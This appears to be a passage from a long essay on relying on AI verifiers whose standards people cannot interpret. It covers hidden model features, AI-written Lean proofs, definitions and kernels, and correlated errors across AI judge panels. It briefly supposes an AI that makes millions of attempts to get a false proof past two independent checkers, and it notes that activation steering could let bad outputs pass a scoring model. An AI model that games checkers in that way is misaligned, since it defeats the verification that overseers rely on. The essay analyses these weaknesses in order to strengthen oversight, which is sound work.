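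To test the rankings, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and checked its top 10,000 combinations, under 1% of the total, against papers published in 2025. When the system ranked by coherence alone, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared that year, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection had used all three atoms together. Giving some weight to unlikeliness raised the number of new combinations to 40 but lowered the total to 453. With nearly all the weight on unlikeliness, the list contained none of the 2025 combinations, perhaps because the ideas made no sense or because nobody had worked on them yet.

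People had no trouble understanding the results, as one would expect, because the system can only recombine concepts already in the literature. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees judged a sample of its ideas and gave them the same average score for overall quality as ideas from a leading language model.

Suppose a hospital's model-written checklist required each drug summary to say whether the patient might already be taking the same painkiller in a cold remedy. Perhaps none of the hospital's pharmacists would have proposed that item, but they would all see the point of it. People can assess an idea they would probably not have proposed, since they can understand and debate it as soon as they hear it.

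### Distinctions for which people have no concept

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) considers the stronger possibility that a language model uses an internal distinction for which people have no adequate concept. The paper calls such a distinction a *xeno-representation*. If $M$ is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ is the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, then the xeno-representations are $M \setminus H$.

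Part of their case is a counting argument:

1. At a given point in its calculation, a network is in some internal state, which is a list of activations.
2. A property of these states divides them into those that have it and those that don't. Every set of states therefore defines a property.
3. People communicate in finite descriptions, whether in words, mathematics or computer code. All the finite descriptions could go into a single numbered list.
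4. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states. Georg Cantor proved that the sets one can form from infinitely many things are too numerous for any such list.

Therefore some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

Real networks store each number to a limited number of digits, so they have finitely many states, and a long enough list of states could describe any property. But most properties have no short description. For example, a layer of ten units, each either on or off, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about $10^{148}$ texts of up to 100 characters, so almost none of these properties can be described in a text that short.

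This argument shows that there are far more possible distinctions than convenient descriptions, but it doesn't show which distinctions a trained model uses. The same argument applies to a thermostat's needle, which can point in infinitely many directions and so has more properties than anyone could describe. The thermostat uses only one of those properties, whether the needle is past the set temperature. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the possible divisions are arbitrary, and that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

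The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant to real models. A trained model consists of code and a finite list of parameters, which together are a finite description of any distinction it computes. No such model could use the properties that Cantor's theorem places beyond description. However, a complete description can be useless to people. Several billion parameters may fully specify category 17, but no pharmacist could learn from them what the category is.

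The phrase "no adequate concept" could mean that nobody has the concept yet or that nobody could ever acquire it. Nobody had the concept of entropy in 1800, and physics students now learn it in a term. The grandmaster study suggests that people can also learn some of AlphaZero's distinctions. Results are beyond human assessment only if people could not acquire the concept however long they tried. This is much harder to establish, because a pharmacist who can't grasp category 17 after fifty examples might grasp it after five thousand.

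### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Researchers might try to read a verifier's standard by using interpretability methods to look inside the model. The simplest method is a probe. To find out whether a judge model keeps track of bleeding risk, researchers collect summaries that mention the risk and others that don't, and train a small program to tell the two groups apart using the model's activations. A probe can only find concepts that somebody already has labels for. Pierucci and colleagues think this is partly why researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models.

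Other methods can start without labels. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A name that fits those inputs can still mislead people about what the feature does in the model. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which such features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model computed next.

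Natural Language Autoencoders translate activations into an English description and then try to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Errors in the reconstruction reflect information missing from the description. A large error might mean that English has no words for what the model represents, but it might also mean that the translation was poor.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can *designate* a representation without being able to *interpret* it. Designating a representation means specifying where it is, how to detect it and what happens when someone changes it. Interpreting it means saying what distinction it makes in terms that people understand. A candidate xeno-representation would be one that researchers can find reliably and that affects the model's behaviour, but for which every proposed label fits badly or keeps changing.

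For example, engineers at the hospital might find a pattern in the scoring model's activations that is strong for summaries in category 17 and weak for others. They can predict the verdict on a new summary by measuring the pattern's strength. If they weaken the pattern, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.40, while weakening random patterns by the same amount barely changes it. The engineers have found part of the model's standard and can control its effect, but neither they nor the chief pharmacist can say what makes a summary belong in category 17.

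This kind of control is useful. If the category turned out to respond to a change of typeface, the engineers could switch it off. But they could also change a verdict without knowing whether they should, and someone who wanted bad summaries to pass could use the same technique.

The hospital could also test any proposed label. Suppose the model describes category 17 as "clarity of risk". Pharmacists could use that label to sort 100 new summaries and compare their choices with the model's. Agreement on 95 would make the label good enough for most purposes. If they agreed on only 70, the model would be using a different criterion, and the 30 disagreements would be the best place to start looking for it.

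Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature whose label only roughly fits. It responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that ends on an unexpected chord, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. People could call this "a revised expectation", but the model might be using a more precise distinction that people have no word for. Davidson's argument doesn't exclude this, because it allows for individual concepts that don't translate. The example is hypothetical so far, but Pierucci and colleagues offer a method for finding real ones.

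### Whether models converge on the same representations

Unfamiliar concepts would be less of a concern if every capable system, including the human brain, ended up representing the world in much the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

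Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence came from the way researchers had measured similarity. Larger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated, because they have more dimensions and because researchers search more pairs of layers for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts so that they no longer matched, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

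Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

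*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures cover all the items and depend on numerical similarities. The paper adds an overall measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, this measure finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counts the links that two models share. More capable models agreed more on this measure too. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match closely, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Models therefore seem to converge on which things are related, both locally and overall, and much less on how closely they are related.

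Extending this to people requires a further assumption. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether better models also match recordings of brain activity more closely, and says this would follow from the Platonic hypothesis only if brains share the same ideal representation.

Models that represent a question in the same way may handle it differently afterwards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of language models' representations on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. Gröger and colleagues found that network size can inflate this measure, although that would probably raise both figures. Two verifiers could therefore represent a drug summary in much the same way but apply different standards to it.

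Pierucci and colleagues point out that even complete convergence would not make a concept intelligible to people, because two models can share a distinction that no person has. Suppose a second hospital trains its own scoring model, and it groups the same summaries into a category 17. This would suggest that the category is more than an accident of one training run, though both models might have picked up the same quirk from similar records. The pharmacists at both hospitals still wouldn't know what the category is. Agreement about neighbours would be some help, because the pharmacists could study the summaries that both models place closest to a new one. Like the grandmasters, they would have a set of examples, but they would have to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

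## Formal mathematics: proofs, definitions and checkers written by AI

In formal mathematics, every term has a written definition that anyone can look up, so nobody has to work out a concept from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's. A program also checks each step of each proof. If people can safely accept results from an AI they don't understand, doing so should be easiest here. But AI systems now write many of the definitions as well as the proofs, and one has written a checking program.

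### What people still have to read

A result in Lean has four parts, and each needs a different kind of trust:

- The *statement* says what the theorem claims. A person has to read it, since the kernel can't judge its meaning.
- The *definitions* settle what the words in the statement mean. Someone has to check these too, but many results can share them. According to Hales, Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.
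- The *proof* can come from an expert, a student or an AI. Nobody has to trust its author, since a bad proof should fail the check.
- The *kernel* does the checking, so everyone who relies on the result has to trust it.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example of a bad statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. In Buzzard's example, the code loads Mathlib and then defines "FermatsLastTheorem" to mean

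$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ in Lean include 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0 and $n$ is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean accepts the definition because the statement is well formed, but it would reject any attempt to prove it.

Anyone trying to write the proof would therefore discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had also accidentally added the condition that $c$ is smaller than $a$. Then $a^n$ would already be bigger than $c^n$, a student could prove the statement in a line or two, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of something called FermatsLastTheorem.

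### Four questions about AI-written code

Buzzard's Xena post proposes four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. In substance, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually answer the first question quickly, but some statements need a lot of new code. For example, one proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

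The second question can be hard to answer without a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question is necessary because Lean lets authors leave gaps to fill in later or add axioms, and a long file may give a familiar name a new meaning. A tool called Comparator looks for these problems. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies one file with the statement to prove, another with the proposed solution, and a list of permitted axioms. The first file can be short enough for a person to read even when the second is long.

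The kernel answers the fourth question, and cautious users run several kernels by different programmers.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a statement that people wrote

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after finding it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a four-page note came with it. Hardly anyone will read the proof's 17 million lines, but nobody needs to in order to know what it proves, because people had already added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib.

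Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how it got there. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad\text{and}\quad s \ne 1,\quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

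When Loeffler first announced a Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the condition $s \ne 1$. In ordinary mathematics $\zeta$ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean usually have a value everywhere, so the library fills such gaps with conventions like $1/0 = 0$. The construction therefore gave $\zeta(1)$ a value, but it was far from obvious which one. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the value were 0, then $s = 1$ would be a counterexample and the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would be trivially false. After a delicate calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value was about −0.98, so the original statement was correct, but only by luck. They warned that an AI might one day exploit an oversight like this and prove something much easier than the real conjecture.

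A reader can confirm that Mathlib's $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function without retracing its construction, which starts from an integral that looks nothing like the textbook definition. Only one function is differentiable everywhere except at 1 and equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ whenever the real part of $s$ is greater than 1. Mathlib contains proofs that its $\zeta$ has both properties, so it must be that function.

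The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several kernels had accepted the proof. Anyone with a computer that has roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main check using the files from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

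The release also extends the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of $\zeta$. The statements for these came with the release and had not been through Mathlib's review. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause, using Lean to prove what would go wrong if a clause were weaker. In two of the statements, for example, changing "the real part is greater than 0" to "at least 0" would allow counterexamples. The statements are only about twenty lines long in total, so a mathematician could do the same in an afternoon.

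The proof may also become easier to study. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten version that includes a compact edition of about 76,000 lines. That is still about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page, but a group of specialists could eventually work through it.

### The classification of finite simple groups: definitions that AI wrote

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof was written by about 100 mathematicians and fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that put the proof into Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. They had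 to resolve 34 notable departures from the published arguments.

The theorem's statement mentions every group on the list, so its meaning depends on how the code defines each one. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, and the statement takes its definitions from another library, Tau Ceti. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes Tau Ceti as AI-authored. People decide what it should contain, and AI systems review the code against published rubrics. In his Xena post, Buzzard estimates that the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

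This argument is reasonable, though it may sound circular. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If Tau Ceti's "Monster" were some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. The argument is weaker if a definition is too loose and lets in extra groups, because the statement would still be true and might be easier to prove. A definition loose enough to admit everything would make the theorem trivial. A trivial theorem is unlikely to need a proof of 43 million lines, but a slightly loose definition could go unnoticed.

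People could check definitions of the sporadic groups without reading them, because each sporadic group is the only finite simple group with its number of elements. The smallest, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, so a Lean proof that Tau Ceti's M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements would show that it is the right group. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) gives proofs of this kind for 15 sporadic groups, using models separate from Tau Ceti's. The infinite families of finite simple groups would need other tests, since some of their members have the same size but are different groups.

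Another way to test a definition is to use it in a different part of mathematics. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) uses the definition of the Monster group in Axiom's library to prove monstrous moonshine, a connection between the Monster and certain functions in number theory. If the library had defined the wrong group, that group would be very unlikely to satisfy the theorem.

But the result also depends on the other library's definitions. After an outside reviewer's report, that library's developers looked for theorems that were true only because nothing met their conditions. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such primes exist. They marked 97 results as vacuous and told people not to cite them. None was a main theorem, but the kernel had accepted all of them.

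Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes connecting the two libraries and calls the underlying problem "semantic debt". Checking what definitions mean is slow and laborious, so people are tempted to build new results on definitions nobody has reviewed. The code still compiles, but users gradually lose track of what they can safely claim. Guu thinks no automatic remedy exists and that people will have to rely on the judgement of maintainers and expert communities.

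### Two checkers that accepted a false proof

The kernel can be wrong too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. This well-known conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda, the main alternative kernel, accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

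*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated faults. Each left out a different check, and the proof passed both. Nanoda's fault had already been fixed in the latest version, but the proof was checked with a week-old copy. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

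In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that proof assistants should have smaller kernels, so that less can go wrong in them. Paulson also doubts the value of a second checker, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that the proof assistant's own kernel had missed. However, De Moura reports that after the Collatz episode, an AI specialised in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. Because the AI was deliberately searching for faults, this result doesn't show how often a second checker would catch a false theorem in normal use.

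A second checker also gives less protection against a system trying to get past both than against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will accept only about one in a million. But an AI that can make millions of attempts, and is rewarded whenever both checkers accept, might find one of those proofs. So far, this concern is theoretical in Lean, where Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug unless explicitly asked to.

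### Con-leche, a kernel written and proved consistent by Claude

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on one for years but hadn't finished it. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to try building a checker that would instead justify each step in a simpler logic based on set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and Breitner abandoned it. One part of it, which rebuilt some of Lean's more complicated definitions from simpler ones, became a separate tool.

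By mid-October Lean came with a new kernel called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Breitner's "heavy supervision". "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each statement and a member of that set to each proof of the statement. The statement $0 = 1$ gets the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The guarantee covers every possible input file, including files designed to fool con-leche.

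The guarantee depends, among other things, on the consistency of the set theory used for the model. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so some assumption like this is unavoidable. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large for the usual axioms to prove they exist. People who use Lean rely on this assumption whenever they check a proof, though no proof they check can establish it.

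The guarantee also depends on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's consistency proof and had earlier accepted the Collatz disproof. If the kernel was wrong again, the guarantee might not hold. For that to happen, Claude's proof would need to contain an error that happened to match a remaining fault in the kernel, and people can reduce this risk by running the proof through other kernels. Someone also has to read the consistency theorem and decide whether the property it states is the one people want from a checker, just as someone had to read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

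Finally, con-leche is written in Lean, so even a correct design could give wrong answers if Lean's compiler translated it incorrectly. Breitner therefore had an AI rewrite it in the programming language Rust, and proved in Lean that the new version, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. Since Rust has a different compiler, the same compiler error is very unlikely to affect both programs.

When the Riemann proof appeared, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support a kind of definition used in the proof. The latest version of con-leche did support it. Sutherland, who ran the checks with help from Claude Code, reports that this version accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron and the official kernel among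 the checkers the proof had passed. Claude had helped find the proof, written one of the programs that checked it, and helped run the checks. Mathematicians who are uneasy about this can ignore con-leche, because kernels written by people accepted the same proof.

### Whether Lean has checked the written argument

AI companies often publish a paper in ordinary mathematical language together with Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the code may not confirm the paper. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In one, an AI receives a formal statement and an informal proof, and has to find any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it has to translate a whole text faithfully, including the argument. Success at the first task doesn't show that the informal proof was right.

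They illustrate this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, which is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that factorised it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have thought the original proof was sound.

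Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up". In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives than appear in the result. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem Lean checked is correct, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also see little doubt about the solution, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

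Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up doesn't need the paper and the code to match. But a mathematician who used the paper's lemma in other work would rely on a bound that the code doesn't establish.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could guarantee a faithful translation of every text. For example, a textbook might contain a long list of equations, each with a number $n$ and some unknowns. For one of these equations, the author defines $m$ as the smallest $n$ for which it has no solution in natural numbers, then sets $r = 1/(m+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

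If $m$ exists, the remark is true and easy to translate. If the equation has a solution for every $n$, then $m$ and $r$ don't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse. Research on which equations have whole-number solutions shows that no program can always tell these cases apart, even if it could perfectly predict whether any other program would eventually stop.

Lean wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake. The equation $x_1 + x_2 = n$ always has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so there is no smallest $n$ without a solution. In Mathlib, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. A careless translation would therefore make $m$ equal to 0 and $r$ equal to 1, and the statement would become $4 = 4$, which Lean would accept.

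This rules out a translator that always succeeds, but we can conclude little from it about ordinary papers. Human translators couldn't always tell the cases apart either. A translator could also add "if $m$ exists" to the formal version, which would at least make the hidden assumption visible. A more practical obstacle, identified in *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), is that ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition, so a text can't be compared with its formal version automatically. Using an AI to translate the Lean code back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to check that translation.

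Using other AI systems to check that a translation is faithful to the original has also failed badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the accuracy checks. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the chosen statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, looked at that book and couldn't find one formalised statement without a fatal error.

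OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. It contained 722 mathematics papers. According to Benjamin Friedman's article in Proofs and Prompts, the company's models had worked on each for an average of three hours. In his Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. In around 38 of these, or 13%, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other papers would fail his four tests, but for many of them nobody had yet carried out the tests.

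### How much of the checking AI wrote

The table shows how much of the verification method AI wrote in each case, and which kinds of understanding a mathematician who knows Lean can have. "None" means that people wrote both the standard and the checkers, even if an AI wrote the proof.

| Case | Degree of AI authorship | Repeatable | Followable | Readable | Justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None with the official kernel; 2 with con-leche | Yes | No, too long | Yes | Yes |
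| Classification of finite simple groups | 3 (definitions) | Yes, with a large enough computer | No, too long | Only after checking the definitions | Yes for the formal statement |
| Con-leche | 2 | Yes | In outline | Yes | Yes, if the set theory is consistent |
| Collatz "disproof" | None | Yes, with the faulty versions | Yes, once shortened | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's October release | 3 where a model wrote the formal statement | Yes, if the code compiles | Mostly not | Yes, but it may not match the paper | Yes for the formal statement |

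None of these cases reaches the fourth degree, where an AI forms the concepts used in the standard. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof may well contain concepts that no mathematician has a name for, but people can still tell what the proof establishes because those concepts don't appear in the statement it proves. Category 17 is different because it is part of the standard the hospital uses to judge its summaries.

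This protection would disappear if an AI began to state its theorems in terms of its own concepts. Mathematicians would still have one advantage over the pharmacists, because they could look up an exact definition of each concept and trace every term in it back to Mathlib. But the definition might be ten thousand lines long and give them no idea why the theorem mattered.

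## Accepting results when the standard behind them is not understood

Even if nobody ever works out what category 17 is, the chief pharmacist has to decide whether to release the summaries that the scoring model passes. According to premises 3 and 4 of the worry, she can't tell whether the model's standard is sound and has no adequate replacement for it. Yet people often accept things they can't explain. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and that they still use lithium that way. Clinical results gave doctors a reason to use these treatments, and a verifier's results can also give people a reason to rely on it.

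### Track record

Suppose pharmacists pick 300 of the model's verdicts at random, investigate each one thoroughly, and find no mistakes. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding none would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or just under 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ checks with no mistakes rule out error rates above roughly $3/n$ at that confidence, so it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

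This is a good reason to rely on the model even if nobody knows what category 17 means, so the second half of premise 3 doesn't follow from the first.

The 1% covers all verdicts together, but the pharmacist worries most about bad summaries that pass. If only 30 of the 300 summaries were bad, she has seen the model reject all 30, which shows only that it misses fewer than about 10% of bad summaries.

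The figure also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose one summary in 200 is about a newly approved drug, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its overall error rate is still only 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 summaries has a 22% chance of including none about new drugs. The hospital could check new drugs separately if it thought to, but it can't separately check a group of cases that nobody has noticed.

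The results that matter most are often unlike those in the track record. To check a verdict, people need another way to find the right answer, such as following patients for a year. They therefore build records on questions they can already answer, although an AI's help is most valuable on questions they can't. A model that has been right about 300 familiar drug interactions may next have to judge a drug that nobody has taken with warfarin. Disasters are also hard to sample because they are rare.

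In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector to pick out false claims that two language models had both accepted. The detector ranked a false claim above a true one up to 82% of the time on the kinds of question it was trained on, but only 64–66% of the time on new sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have trusted the detector far too much on new questions.

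### Agreement among verifiers

The hospital could also ask a second verifier. If two verifiers each wrongly pass 1% of bad summaries, and their errors are independent, they will both pass only 0.01% of them. If they make exactly the same errors, they will both pass 1%, and the second verifier has added nothing. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. If one verifier wrongly passes a share $a$ of bad results and the other a share $b$, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both pass is

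$$ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If two verifiers each have an error rate of 1% and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, their joint error rate is about 0.27%. The second verifier would still catch nearly three-quarters of what the first one missed, but the joint error rate would be 27 times the rate if their errors were independent.

The 0.26 is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from different families, using one way of reading verdicts from the models' activations. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.36. Mixing families helped little overall, since both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they didn't. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. These models erred so often that many of their joint errors would have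 happened by chance, so a more accurate second model could help as much as a more independent one.

Models from rival companies can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They are trained on much of the same text, so they may all learn the wrong maximum dose of a drug from a widely copied web page. Developers also use similar training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers. As verifiers improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a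 second verifier may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Larger panels don't solve this. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. From the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi = 0.391$, Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

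$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member.

Some of these "errors" may really be differences in how people and models use a word. People disagreed to a medium or high degree on two-thirds of the items, and in about half of the unanimous mistakes, the models called something a contradiction when most people didn't. If all nine models use "contradiction" more broadly than people do, their agreement reflects a shared standard that differs from ours. More votes from similar models would only make that standard look better supported.

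A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for online shopping. It estimated that the 21 together were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. The chief pharmacist could reasonably count nine agreeing models as two or three opinions. She would gain more from a check that works differently, such as following what happens to patients. But even unrelated faults can coincide, as they did in the two Lean checkers that accepted the false Collatz disproof.

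A person can sometimes reject a verdict without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error that can be found without an answer key. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check can't catch it. A verifier with a coherent but mistaken standard would pass for the same reason.

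### Benchmarks for a "post-comprehension regime"

Contradictions are one kind of flaw that people can recognise without understanding the whole. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build a method of testing on this idea. They define a "post-comprehension regime" as one in which existing benchmarks can no longer measure significant progress, because of at least one of these conditions:

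- people can't reliably write questions hard enough for the best models;
- they can't check a proposed reference answer;
- they can't evaluate a whole solution;
- they can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

One proposed replacement for an answer key is "critique-resilient correctness". One model writes a question and answers it. The question is used only if that answer survives criticism from every other model. Another model then answers the question, and the first model looks for a specific error in that answer, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. Models not involved in the dispute vote on whether the criticism is right, and people decide when the vote isn't unanimous. An answer counts as correct if no criticism of it succeeds.

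The method's two main assumptions are that wrong answers contain errors someone can demonstrate from a short excerpt, and that whoever decides the disputes never upholds a false criticism. Even if both hold, only a rejection is conclusive. An answer that survives may contain an error the critics missed, and Marro and colleagues accept that better critics might find it later.

They tried the method on eight models, which newer ones have since overtaken, using 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. The resulting ranking was similar to those from three mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions, replaced the human adjudicators. This supports the claim that a weak judge can settle narrow disputes between stronger models. But the people in the study had advanced degrees and could use any tools they liked, so the study doesn't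 show how they would cope with mathematics that was beyond them.

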